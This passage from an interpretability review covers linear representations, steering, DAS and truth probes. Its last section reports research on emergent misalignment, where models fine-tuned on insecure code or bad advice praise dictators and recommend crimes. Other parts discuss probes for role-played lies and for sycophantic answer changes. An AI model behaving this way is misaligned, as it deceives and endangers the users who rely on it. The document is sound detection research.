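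Texts with many intermediate temperatures would show whether a latent stands for a temperature direction or covers only one range of temperatures. Bhalla and colleagues plot a latent's activity against the value of the concept, as neuroscientists do for single neurons. If the latent stands for a direction, its activity should keep rising with temperature once it is active. If it covers one range, its activity should rise and then fall. Two groups of labelled texts cannot distinguish these patterns, however many methods a researcher applies to them.

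Bhalla and colleagues look for the latents that belong to one curve by checking which latents tend to be active together or to exclude one another. This recovered the original groups in their artificial data. Grouping latents by similar decoder directions, as Engels and colleagues did, can miss some that belong together.

The assumption that concepts combine by addition can also fail for SAE latents in ordinary text. In *Beyond a Bag of Features*, Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak (2026) added adjectives to nouns one at a time and recorded which latents were active on the noun. If latents stood for concepts that add up, "yellow shovel" would keep the latents for "shovel" and gain some for "yellow". Instead, latents active on the plain noun dropped out as adjectives were added, although SAEs trained on artificial sums of features can keep such latents active.

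Some of the lost latents may never have represented the noun itself. The SAE's design can also cause losses. In a TopK SAE, each latent that an adjective switches on at the noun must switch another one off, even if the model's own concepts add perfectly. Bolik and colleagues also report results mainly for a small model with 270 million parameters.

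## Causal tests and the assumptions they bring with them

Nonlinear probes and plots of activations show what information a network holds and what shape it takes, but researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses it. Steering is one such intervention, yet on the ring of seven days it seemed to confirm a weekend direction even though the weekend was not a separate variable. A causal test can therefore rest on the same assumption as a probe or an SAE latent. By Schupbach's criterion, a causal test adds support for a direction only if its result would probably have been different had the concept been encoded in some other way.

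### Adding, deleting and swapping

Steering by adding a vector, h + a·v, assumes that the same v works from every starting point. It would count against this assumption if v changed the concept for some inputs but not others, or if intermediate strengths changed the output in unwanted ways. A single success at one strength is weak evidence for the assumption, as the ring example showed.

Projecting a direction out replaces h with

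h − (v·h)·v

where v has length one. This deletes whatever lies along v and leaves the rest. If the model goes on using the concept, at least part of the encoding lies elsewhere, on other directions or on a curve. If the model stops using it, the information lay at least partly along v, but it need not have been linearly readable. In the earlier network that writes emotionally, deleting a single number removes "emotional" completely, although no linear probe can detect it. Deletion can also destroy more than the concept, so researchers have to check other outputs as well.

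An interchange intervention uses two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the network on the source, records an activation, and then runs the network on the base with part of its activation replaced by the same part from the source. Copying the whole activation assumes nothing about how the network encodes the concept. Copying only the part along a direction v gives

h_base + (v·h_source − v·h_base)·v

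The hypothesis predicts what the output should be after each swap, and the share of correct predictions is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This test can also give good results on a ring. Suppose a researcher swaps the coordinate along the weekend direction between different days, and the later layers score each day by a dot product. The output should be a weekend day exactly when the source is one. This holds for all 20 ordered pairs that combine a weekend day with a weekday. Of the other 22 pairs, only two fail: copying Monday's or Friday's coordinate into Wednesday gives (0.22, 0), which points midway between Saturday and Sunday even though the source is a weekday. The accuracy is 40 out of 42, or 95 per cent, and would be 100 per cent if the researcher used only pairs that differ in the concept. The same swap does badly if the hypothesis is about the specific day, since copying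 Saturday's coordinate into Tuesday produces Sunday.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns which part of an activation to swap. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. The researcher proposes an algorithm that might solve the task and picks one of its intermediate variables. A matrix rotates the activation, the researcher replaces a fixed number of the new coordinates with those from a source input, and the inverse matrix rotates the result back. Training adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs after a swap match the algorithm's outputs when the chosen variable takes its value from the source input. Because a rotation is linear, the swapped coordinates always span a linear subspace.

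| Intervention | Assumes a linear subspace? | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Adding v | Yes, and one vector for every input | The effect depends on the starting point |
| Projecting out v | Yes, one that contains the whole concept | The model goes on using the concept |
| Swapping the whole activation | No | None, because the swap does not test the shape |
| Swapping along chosen directions | Yes | Wrong outputs for some pairs, including pairs with the same value |
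| DAS | Yes, of a size fixed in advance | Low accuracy on new inputs at every reasonable size |

None of these negative results is decisive. DAS can fail because the encoding is curved, but also because training went badly or because the variable is not in that layer.

### A direction that works through a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda argue in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that DAS can also succeed for the wrong reason. They illustrate this with a network that turns an input x into the activation (x, 0, x) and outputs twice the second number plus the third, so its output is x. Only the third number carries the input to the output. The first varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second, which they call dormant, could affect the output but is always zero.

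With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0), rescaled to length one, changes the activation from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if this direction carried the input. But swapping the first two numbers completely gives (5, 0, 1), and the output stays at 1. The first swap changed the output because it added half of the difference in the disconnected first number to the dormant second one.

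Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small, using a task called indirect object identification. The model reads that Mary and John visited a shop and that John then handed milk to someone, and has to supply "Mary", the name that appears only once. Earlier work had traced how attention heads pass on whether that name came first or second, and had found no important role for the feed-forward block in layer 8. Makelov and colleagues nevertheless used DAS to learn a direction for name position among that block's 3,072 hidden units. For comparison, they learned another in the main activation after layer 8, through which all the earlier layers' results at that token have to pass.

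They measured how much of the model's preference for the correct name a swap removed. A value above 100 per cent means that the model prefers the wrong name on average. They then removed the part of each direction that the relevant later weights map to zero.

| Swapped part | Feed-forward block | Main activation |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without the unreadable part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
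| Everything at that location | −8% | 123.6% |

In the main activation, all three swaps have similar effects. In the feed-forward block, most of the learned direction's effect depends on a part of it that cannot influence the output by itself, and copying the whole block slightly strengthens the correct answer. Makelov and colleagues also found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. They expect such directions in any feed-forward block between two components that communicate a feature, but think it implausible that all these blocks take part in the task.

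In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They regard these directions as facts about distributed representations. They also apply the test to the third number of the toy activation, a direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful. Removing the unreadable part of this direction leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). Swapping with that vector gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject a faithful direction.

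The figure of 1.8 depends on not rescaling the shortened vector. If we rescale it to length one, as a swap along a direction requires, the output is 5 and the sound direction passes. Rescaling does not fix the test in the toy network, because the diagonal direction then passes too. Without rescaling, the diagonal keeps 40 per cent of its effect and the sound direction only 20 per cent. The toy network's later weights respond to only one direction, so every remainder points the same way. In GPT-2, the remainder can point anywhere in a space of up to 768 dimensions, so the test may be able to distinguish the sound direction from the diagonal.

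Wu and colleagues' objection to the GPT-2 experiment is stronger. Swapping along the learned direction in the feed-forward block changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, compared with 74.8 per cent for the direction in the main activation. They interpret the low rate as a failure to find any relevant structure. They add that a swap that lowers the probability of the correct name from 0.505 to 0.5025 removes about half of the preference without changing the answer. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, arguing that several components often contribute to one signal, so three with effects of this size would together change the answer.

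Makelov and colleagues also accept that rotating the toy activation can make the "illusory" direction the faithful one. Their case therefore depends on treating feed-forward blocks and attention heads as meaningful units. The two groups still agree on the measurements, including the finding that a direction in the main activation works much better. Most probes and steering vectors use that activation, where this failure seems less likely.

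### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) studies a more general version of the same pattern. It proves that for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts push the output in the opposite direction.

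The toy network has this property exactly. Swapping along (1, 1, 0) raises the output by 4 and swapping along (1, −1, 0) lowers it by 4, so swapping both numbers leaves the output unchanged. Training with an objective that rewards a larger effect will produce the first direction, not the second.

The sentiment direction that Tigges and colleagues trained with DAS scored 109.8 per cent on a scale where copying whole activations gives 100. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, Tanyel and Ayvaz found that one learned direction in the last activation before the output moved the sentiment of the answer three times as far as copying that entire activation did. Most of the excess disappeared when they changed only the training objective, from producing the largest possible effect to matching the effect of the whole activation. A large effect from a learned direction is therefore partly a product of the training. Copying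 the whole activation involves no training, so it provides a reference for judging the direction.

### What happens without the linearity assumption

The rotation in DAS is one kind of alignment map, a function that matches parts of an activation to variables of the algorithm. The test's definition requires only that this map be reversible, so that researchers can transform an activation, swap some coordinates and transform it back. The map can therefore be nonlinear, which looks like an obvious improvement since some concepts may lie on curves.

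Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on the map, the test cannot fail. Take any network and any algorithm for a task. Some map will make every swap give the output that the algorithm predicts, under five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as strings of text are.
2. Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has at least one activation that leads to it.
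4. The network has room for the algorithm's variables, in an order that matches the order of its layers.
5. The network solves the task.

The second condition means that an activation identifies its input, however the network processes that input. A complicated enough map can therefore carry out the algorithm in place of the network, by recovering the input from the activation, computing the algorithm's variables and giving each variable its own coordinates. A swap may then produce a combination of values that no input gives, but the third condition ensures that some activation has the right output, and the map can send the combination to that activation.

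These conditions are fairly mild. Sutter and colleagues show that transformers with random weights almost surely satisfy the second, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory when the vocabulary is large, although language models seem able to produce practically all their outputs. But the theorem establishes only that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues describe it as a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof does not show that training would find such a map from a limited number of examples.

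They therefore trained nonlinear maps, using reversible neural networks in place of the rotation. The first task was to decide whether (x₁ = x₂) = (x₃ = x₄), where each x is a list of four numbers. One candidate algorithm works out the two inner equalities and then compares them. Its interchange accuracy fell sharply in the third layer of a small trained network when the maps were linear, but was close to perfect in all three layers when they were nonlinear. The most complex maps also exceeded 80 per cent accuracy on the first layer of networks with random weights, which had learned nothing about equality.

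For one algorithm, which stores a copy of x₁ as its intermediate variable, accuracy stayed near 50 per cent with every type of map. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their nonlinear maps, since the activations do seem to contain x₁. The "any algorithm" result therefore applies to unlimited maps, not to every map that researchers can train.

The second task was indirect object identification, with Pythia models of 31 to 410 million parameters. The candidate algorithm has one variable, which records whether the giver in the second sentence is the first or the second person named. Nonlinear maps reached 100 per cent interchange accuracy on models with random weights. They also aligned the algorithm, less accurately, with the fully trained 31- and 70-million-parameter models, which cannot do the task. Networks that fail the task do not meet the theorem's fifth condition,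 so the proof does not cover these results.

For the largest model, Sutter and colleagues repeated the test at different stages of training. A map with eight layers was nearly perfect throughout, even before the model had learned anything. Maps with one or two layers became perfect only as training went on. Linear maps came close to perfect only in the fully trained model, and their accuracy roughly followed the model's, which began to rise around step 3,000.

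This leaves researchers with what Sutter and colleagues call the non-linear representation dilemma. If they allow only linear maps, every success identifies a subspace, as it did for the weekend. A failure, such as the one at the third layer in the equality task, could mean either that the variable is absent or that the network encodes it along a curve. A nonlinear map could distinguish these explanations if it failed whenever the variable was absent, but sufficiently flexible ones succeed even on untrained networks. Flexible probes raise a similar problem because they can learn the task themselves, and using interventions instead of probes does not solve it.

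### Ways to limit the map

One response is to accept a nonlinear map only if it is simple. The Pythia results suggest that this would capture something real, because the variable became accessible to simpler maps as the model learned the task. But researchers would have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to decide. They say that their results intuitively favour linear encoding, because the linear map follows the model's performance most closely, but that they cannot justify this formally. Even the linear map was sometimes more accurate than the model, so it may have learned part of the task too.

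Testing on new kinds of input is easier to defend. When Sutter and colleagues used different names for training and testing, their nonlinear map did badly on the new ones. It had evidently learned something about particular names rather than a general variable for name position. This control would also expose a direction trained on a single pair of facts, a practice Wu and colleagues criticise in another of Makelov and colleagues' experiments. But it does not protect against dormant pathways. Makelov and colleagues obtained the 46.7 per cent when they tested their direction in the feed-forward block on new names, objects, places and sentence templates.

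A comparison with random weights does expose that direction, because an equally strong one exists when the block has learned nothing. It also disqualifies the eight-layer map on Pythia. The comparison is less informative when the random network scores low. An interchange intervention works only if the activation encodes a variable and later layers respond to it, and a random network may lack both. A linear map that works only after training might therefore reflect a change in the later layers, with the encoding no more linear than before. Randomising one block at a time, as Makelov and colleagues did, makes it easier to see which part of the network matters.

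Researchers can also steer along a curve without training the intervention on the model's output. They compute the average activation for each value of a concept and fit a smooth curve through the averages. Because the curve is fitted only to activations, it cannot learn the task. If the concept is a direction, the averages lie on a straight line and this method gives the same result as adding a vector. Otherwise, steering along the curve and adding a vector can produce different intermediate activations, even when they start and end at the same points.

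On the ring, for instance, the straight path from Wednesday to Saturday has the same endpoints as the path round the circle through Thursday and Friday. Halfway along either path, the activation points between Thursday and Friday, but its length is 1 on the circle and only 0.22 on the straight path. The dot products that favour those two days are therefore less than a quarter as large on the straight path. If the later layers turn these dot products into probabilities in the usual way, the model should be much less certain halfway along the straight path, which an experiment can check.

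Sarfati and colleagues' work on lists of numbers is the clearest case of such a difference, because only the curved path left the spread of the predictions nearly unchanged. They got a similar result when they let the probe direction change gradually with the mean instead of keeping it fixed. These results are evidence against that model representing the mean along a single direction, but they do not prove that it uses every point on the fitted curve. Gupta and colleagues' weekday results are a reason to repeat the comparison at an early layer.

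### Probes confined to directions that affect the output

Causal measurements can also improve a linear method without testing whether linearity is right. Shafran and Geva published an example in October 2026, *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. They define a concept's expression as the total probability P of a set of words associated with it. For a small push along a direction,

change in P ≈ capacity × responsiveness × alignment

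Capacity is how strongly the push changes the scores of the possible next tokens. Alignment is the correlation between those changes and whether each token belongs to the concept's word set. Responsiveness equals √(P(1 − P)), so it is 0.5 when P is one half and about 0.01 when P is one in ten thousand. A steering vector can therefore have very little effect in a context where the concept's words are unlikely, even if the concept has a direction and the vector points along it.

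Shafran and Geva measured these factors for 50 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. In any one context, the output was mainly sensitive to a few dozen of several thousand directions. Mean differences had 26 per cent more capacity than linear probes, which helps explain why the best probe and the best steering direction differ.

They then identified the 128 directions to which the output was most sensitive on each concept's texts, and trained a linear probe restricted to the span of those directions. These "causal probes" detected concepts with a median accuracy of 90.4 per cent, compared with 93.8 per cent for ordinary probes. Their median steering scores were higher than those of ordinary probes, by 118 per cent in Gemma, 57 per cent in Qwen, 23 per cent in Mistral and 17 per cent in Llama, and were often close to those of the mean difference.

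So one direction can serve for both detection and steering with little loss. This makes it more plausible that probes and mean differences pick up related information. But the causal probe is still a single vector, and the researchers chose its subspace for its effect on the output. Its success would not show whether the model represents the concept as a direction or as an arc of a ring.

Shafran and Geva also computed, for each context, the direction that would most increase the concept's expression. In most of the models, the best directions for one concept in two different contexts had a cosine similarity below 0.2. A direction taken from one context kept less than a tenth of the locally best direction's alignment in early layers of another context, and at most 40 per cent in later layers. This is evidence against the claim that adding the same vector has the same effect in every context.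 It is weaker evidence against linear readability, because the activation could encode a concept the same way in every context while later layers respond to it differently.

### Separate directions without separate control

If concepts have their own directions, one might expect to be able to steer them one at a time. Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested this in *From Isolation to Entanglement*. They generated sentences labelled for voice, tense, sentiment and domain (such as news or science), which let them control how strongly these concepts were correlated. They then trained several types of SAE on activations from Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

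By the usual measures, the SAEs separated the concepts well. Most latents responded to only one concept, although each concept was spread over many latents. A probe needed at least ten latents before adding more gave diminishing returns. Linear probes were accurate on their own concept and at chance on the others. Yet steering with a latent generally changed several concepts at once, even when the concepts were uncorrelated in the SAE's training data. Mueller and colleagues also report that the latents affected non-overlapping subspaces, so overlap between their directions does not explain the result.

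The later layers may mix concepts that are separate in the activation. Steering can also be unselective in a fully linear model, as in the earlier example where steering with the probe direction for gender also changed the language. A researcher who had measured only gender would have counted that vector as a success, and its perfect match with the gender probe would have made the mistake harder to notice.

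## Two cases: truthfulness and emergent misalignment

Researchers have published directions for truthfulness and for emergent misalignment, the broad bad behaviour that follows from fine-tuning on narrow data. They supported these directions with interventions, and later studies tried them on new texts, layers and models. Those studies test for the effects of shared contrast data more thoroughly than for the effects of structure in the input, and they hardly test for the effects of shared linear form.

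### The single truth direction

In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to tell true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. The training statements were all affirmative. When Levinstein and Herrmann inserted "not" into the statements, the classifier lost roughly 20 per cent of its accuracy, according to *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2025). Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the classifier had learned a feature that goes with truth in the training statements but not elsewhere, according to *Truth is Universal* (Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler, 2024). So a nonlinear probe had picked up a confound in its contrast data, as a linear probe can.

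In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) responded with sets of short, unambiguous statements about cities, Spanish words and the sizes of numbers, and negated versions of some of them. They compared three linear methods in LLaMA-2 models: a logistic probe, the mean difference, and contrast-consistent search, which looks for a direction that separates statements from their opposites without using truth labels.

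They also tested whether the probes were only detecting likely text, since a true statement such as "The city of Paris is in France" is also likely text. In the Spanish set, truth had a correlation of 0.95 with the probability the largest model assigned to the statement, and in the negated Spanish set the correlation was −0.89. Probes trained to tell likely text from unlikely text did worse than chance on some of the sets where true statements were not reliably the more likely ones. The truth probes therefore detect something more than how likely the text is.

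For the causal test, Marks and Tegmark gave the model a few translation statements labelled TRUE or FALSE, then one more to label. They added each direction to the activations at the end of the last statement. The table shows how far this moved the model's answer on false statements towards its usual answer on true ones, where 1 means it fully reached that answer.

| Training texts | Probe, 13B | Mean difference, 13B | Probe, 70B | Mean difference, 70B |
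|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 0.13 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Cities and negated cities | 0.33 | 0.85 | 0.61 | 0.81 |
| Likely and unlikely text | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.18 | 0.68 |

The truth probes and mean differences classified the Spanish statements about equally well, but their effects differed greatly in the 13-billion-parameter model. Part of that gap comes from scaling. Marks and Tegmark made each push just long enough to raise the method's own score from the false average to the true average. For a probe at an angle to the mean difference, the push's length is that of the mean difference multiplied by the cosine of the angle. Sadeghi and Becker held the side effect fixed, and their TruthfulQA results suggest that length is not the only cause.

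In the bottom row, a mean difference computed from likely and unlikely text, with no facts in it, moved the answers nearly as far as the one for truth. The true statements in the Spanish set are almost always the likely ones, so this intervention could not distinguish a truth direction from a likelihood direction. Repeating it on the negated Spanish statements, where truth and likelihood no longer coincide, would be a much better test.

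### Why negation breaks the direction

Bürger and colleagues explained the failure on negated statements with two directions. Let y be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let p be +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Their model of the activation is

h ≈ μ + y·g + y·p·q

where μ is the average for the topic, g is a general truth vector and q is a vector whose sign depends on negation. The product y·p is +1 for "Paris is in France" and also for "Paris is not in France", so q may simply record that the two names belong together. Marks and Tegmark had suggested "close association" as a feature of this kind.

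On affirmative statements the mean difference is 2(g + q), and on negated ones it is 2(g − q). If a researcher takes the first as a probe and scores negated statements with it, the average for true statements minus the average for false ones is

4(g + q)·(g − q) = 4(‖g‖² − ‖q‖²)

On negated statements, the probe is at chance when g and q are equally long, and it labels true ones false and false ones true when q is longer. With equal numbers of affirmative and negated statements, q cancels and the mean difference is 2g. Balancing the statements this way is the same remedy as crossing layout with purpose in the evaluation-awareness data.

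Bürger and colleagues fitted g and q by least squares in layer 12 of LLaMA3-8B, holding out one topic at a time for testing. The general vector separated true from false statements of both kinds with an AUROC close to 1. They found a similar pair of directions in Gemma, LLaMA-2 and Mistral models. Researchers thus used new data to correct the idea of a single truth direction, but they still used a linear method to find the directions.

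How closely the methods agreed still depended on the test. On topics left out of training, the logistic probe was 94.6 per cent accurate, the mean difference 92.2 per cent, and a classifier built on g 93.9 per cent. Bürger and colleagues then had the model play roles, such as an estate agent with a termite problem to hide, and sorted 104 of its clear replies into lies and honest answers. On these replies, the logistic probe was only 79 per cent accurate, compared with 90.5 per cent for the mean difference and 94 per cent for the classifier built on g.

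### Other layers and harder statements

Layer 12 was a special case. In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) trained linear probes at every layer of four Llama and Gemma models. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, q accounted for about 38 per cent of the truth-related variance at layer 7, and g for about 10 per cent. At layer 12 each accounted for about a third, and in the middle layers g accounted for more than q.

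The formula above predicts that a probe trained on affirmative statements about cities should classify negated ones backwards in early layers and correctly in later ones. Poulis and colleagues found this pattern, with an AUROC near 0 between layers 4 and 10 and good transfer from the middle layers on. They conclude that the two-dimensional picture describes a stage in the model's processing rather than a general fact about truth.

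They also made the statements harder to check. A probe trained on "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille" had an AUROC of only 0.57 on similar claims about five cities, while a probe trained on the five-city claims reached 0.82. Probes for sums with one operation transferred badly to sums with two or three. However, the harder statements are also longer, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could tell if they were true. If a model can't work out a sum with three operations, it has no truth value to encode, linearly or otherwise.

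The wording of the prompt also affects the probe. A probe trained on simple factual statements preceded by "Is the following correct?" was almost perpendicular to the one trained without the question. Yet instructions of this kind made the arithmetic probes transfer better to simple facts, an improvement that measuring only the cosine would have missed.

### Does one direction cover every kind of truth?

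Azizian and colleagues argue that truthfulness does not have a single direction shared across tasks. They labelled a model's own answers as right or wrong, which is different from labelling given statements as true or false. They did this for seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, biology and arithmetic, and trained a linear probe on each. In Qwen 2.5 7B, most pairs of probes had a cosine similarity below 0.5, and a probe trained on six of the sets did markedly worse on the seventh than one trained on the seventh itself.

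The word "orthogonal" in their title is too strong. In 3,584 dimensions, random directions have cosines of about 0.02, so a cosine of 0.4 would be a substantial overlap unless shuffled labels produce the same figure. The failed transfer is better evidence than the angles.

In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) found much better transfer in Llama-3.3-70B. Their probes for definitional, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical truth worked well on one another's data, but performed close to chance on two kinds of lying, with an AUROC of about 0.55. In one, the model changes its answer to suit a user's stated belief. In the other, the prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so Ying and colleagues count a true statement as the lie.

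A linear probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each one. Ying and colleagues take this as proof that a general truth direction exists alongside narrower ones, and that training on a single kind of truth fails to find it.

There are two reasons to be careful with that conclusion. First, a probe for literal truth would have an AUROC near 0 on the pretend-dishonesty data, because the labels are reversed. A direction that scores well both there and on ordinary facts can't be tracking literal truth, and may track something closer to whether a statement is what the context calls for. Second, a direction that works everywhere need not be one the model uses as a unit. If each kind of truth had its own perpendicular direction, the sum of those directions could separate true from false statements of every kind. Azizian and colleagues found that adding their seven separate probes together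 worked about as well as training one probe on all seven datasets.

The steering results fit this second possibility. Ying and colleagues steered Llama-3.1-8B on 1,024 factual questions and measured the log of the ratio of the probability of a right answer to that of a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of data raised this log ratio by 0.05 on average, and the general direction lowered it by 0.07, which are changes of 5 to 7 per cent in the ratio itself. The result is only weak evidence because the questions were all factual, which favours directions learned from facts.

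Ying and colleagues also extracted five mutually perpendicular general directions by repeatedly training a probe and deleting its direction. Deleting a probe's direction can leave others that read the same single vector, as in Haufe and colleagues' two-channel example, so this result does not show that truth takes up five dimensions. Deleting the mean difference at each step would have been a stricter test.

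Their way of comparing probes is useful beyond this case. Ordinary cosines between probes accounted for 56 per cent of the variance in how well they transferred, while a version weighted by the covariance of the test activations accounted for 98 per cent:

(w₁·Σw₂) / √((w₁·Σw₁)(w₂·Σw₂))

Ying and colleagues leave the theory behind this close fit to future work, but much of the fit follows from the formula. When Σ is the covariance of the test activations, the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test texts. If the second probe was trained on that kind of text and is nearly perfect, the first probe's agreement with it is almost the same as the first probe's accuracy.

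### What the truthfulness evidence supports

At least some of these directions come from training, not just from the words of the statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports a test of four kinds of probe on layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements about classes of animals. The probes' AUROCs were 0.50 to 0.58 when the model had random weights and 1.0 when it had its trained weights. The one nonlinear probe also scored no higher than 0.58 with random weights, so its flexibility alone was not enough to learn the task on this small set.

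Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) offer a plausible explanation for why a model would learn such a direction. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, they trained a one-layer transformer on data in which true statements tend to appear with other true statements. The network first memorised the facts and only later learned to separate true from false linearly, which helped it predict the rest of the text. A direction learned for that purpose might reflect the reliability of the text as much as the truth of any one statement in it.

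These results don't test whether the encoding is curved. The probes and mean differences are linear, the evidence doesn't include SAE latents, and Poulis and colleagues and Ying and colleagues both say that nonlinear encodings remain possible. The strongest claim the evidence supports is that linear methods can read whether simple factual statements are true from the middle layers of several trained models, that these methods still work when the statements are negated or the topic changes, and that pushing along some of the directions changes whether the model calls a statement true. The evidence does not support a single truth direction that also covers multi-step reasoning and every kind of lie.

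### From bad code to bad character

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models began praising dictators and recommending crimes in answer to questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. Nadaf (2026) notes in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the rate depends heavily on the questions, with 20 per cent of answers misaligned on eight selected questions and 6 per cent on a wider set of 48.

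Two findings from 2025 suggested that emergent misalignment has a common cause inside the model. Soligo and colleagues reported that models fine-tuned on different narrow datasets share nearly the same mean-difference direction for misalignment. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used SAEs to compare versions of GPT-4o and found a "toxic persona" latent. According to *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026), steering with such latents controlled the misalignment.

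Both methods return directions and begin by contrasting misaligned behaviour with aligned behaviour. If fine-tuning on bad advice also makes a model blunter or more sarcastic, a mean difference and a latent can both capture that change in tone. The two 2026 follow-ups address this problem differently.

### A subspace found before fine-tuning

Nadaf looked for the persona in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. Nadaf ran the same response through the model twice, after prompts that described the speaker as either dangerously reckless or cautious. Since the response tokens were identical, the difference in activations had to come from the description. For each of four domains, including code and sports, Nadaf kept the four directions that best captured these differences.

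The four domains' subspaces had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical. That is 657 times the overlap of random subspaces (0.00078), but the ratio isn't decisive, because any contrast that looks alike in every domain will overlap more than random subspaces do. For example, a contrast between writing styles gave an even higher overlap of 0.801. It is more useful to compare the persona and style subspaces with each other. Their overlap was 0.182, so the persona is mostly something other than style.

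Nadaf also measured how three published models, fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice, had shifted from the original model. Their shifts had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters (small sets of weights added in fine-tuning) of matching form. With a proper baseline, this confirms the 2025 finding of convergence, though models fine-tuned on harmless advice would have been a stricter comparison than random adapters.

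The interventions used the persona subspace extracted from the original model. A judge model rated each answer, and an answer counted as misaligned only if it was also coherent.

| Intervention | Result | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the subspace from activations throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% misaligned | 27.7% with nothing removed, 27.5% with a random subspace removed |
| Remove it from the weight gradient throughout fine-tuning | 26.6% misaligned | 26.7% with nothing removed |
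| Remove it from activations after fine-tuning | Misalignment falls by 36% | No fall with a random subspace removed |
| Add it to the original model, at the highest dose within the coherence limit | 45.4% misaligned | None with a random vector |

The first two rows look contradictory, but they are compatible. Suppose that a weight matrix W adds Wx to the activation, where x is its input. Fine-tuning changes W by ΔW, and it also changes x by Δx because earlier layers have changed. Removing a direction v from the weight update makes v·(ΔW x) zero for every x, so the activation's component along v becomes

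v·(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) = v·Wx + v·WΔx

The last term can still grow, so the activations can move along v when different inputs pass through weights that already write to v, even if no update points along v. A developer who checked the weight updates for a persona direction could therefore see nothing unusual while the activations moved along it. The two experiments also trained different weights, so Nadaf compares each only with its own control.

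Removing the subspace during fine-tuning also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, with its score on that behaviour falling from 0.902 to 0. The projection may therefore have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all, and Nadaf says the experiment can't distinguish this from removing misalignment. The random subspace also matched the persona subspace in number of dimensions but not in how much of the activation it carried. It is less likely that the projection merely damaged the model's usual assistant persona, because misalignment stayed at zero when Nadaf left the assistant direction out of the removed subspace.

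Removal after fine-tuning had a smaller effect, about a third. This may be because the finished model has other ways of producing the same behaviour, or because removal at that stage is a weaker intervention. Editing the weights afterwards worked even less well. In one edited model, about 97 per cent of the persona subspace had re-formed inside the space the edit was meant to clear.

### Persona latents in four models

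Vetter and colleagues started from the fine-tuned models instead. They fine-tuned Llama, Qwen and two Gemma models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security answers, and trained matching versions on good answers from the same domains. Comparing the two versions should cancel out any effects of fine-tuning on, for example, medical text that don't depend on the quality of the advice. The harmful versions gave misaligned answers 17 to 35 per cent of the time, and the matching versions almost never did.

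They ran both versions on 44 prompts and ranked SAE latents by the change in their average activity. Most of the 200 latents that changed most were unrelated to alignment. From the rest, they picked 25 to 39 per model whose descriptions mentioned things like jailbreaks, manipulation, sarcasm or refusals. They then steered the harmless versions with each of these latents. The steering figures below are the highest rates reached while no more than 10 per cent of answers were incoherent. Some of the fine-tuned models exceeded that limit.

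| Model | Latents tried | Latents that induced misalignment | Highest rate, one latent | Highest rate, fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35.0% | 27.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 24.6% | 27.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16.3% | 26.7% |

Latents drawn at random from the same 200 almost never worked. In the three models tested, their best rates averaged 0.2 per cent or less, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the chosen latents. So steering does not work with just any latent that fine-tuning changed.

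The strongest latent, in Gemma 3, is normally active on requests for an "evil" or uncensored assistant, so adding it unsurprisingly makes the model talk like one. This does not show that fine-tuning works through that latent. Suppression is better evidence. Steering against one Gemma 2 latent, associated with megalomaniac declarations, brought misalignment in the harmful versions down to about 1 per cent. But the latents that induced misalignment most strongly in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not suppress it across domains, and boosting latents that fine-tuning had weakened also reduced it, so there is evidently more than one way to turn the behaviour on or off. For example, boosting a Llama latent for the assistant describing its role cut the rate from 22.9 to 1.7 per cent in the medical version.

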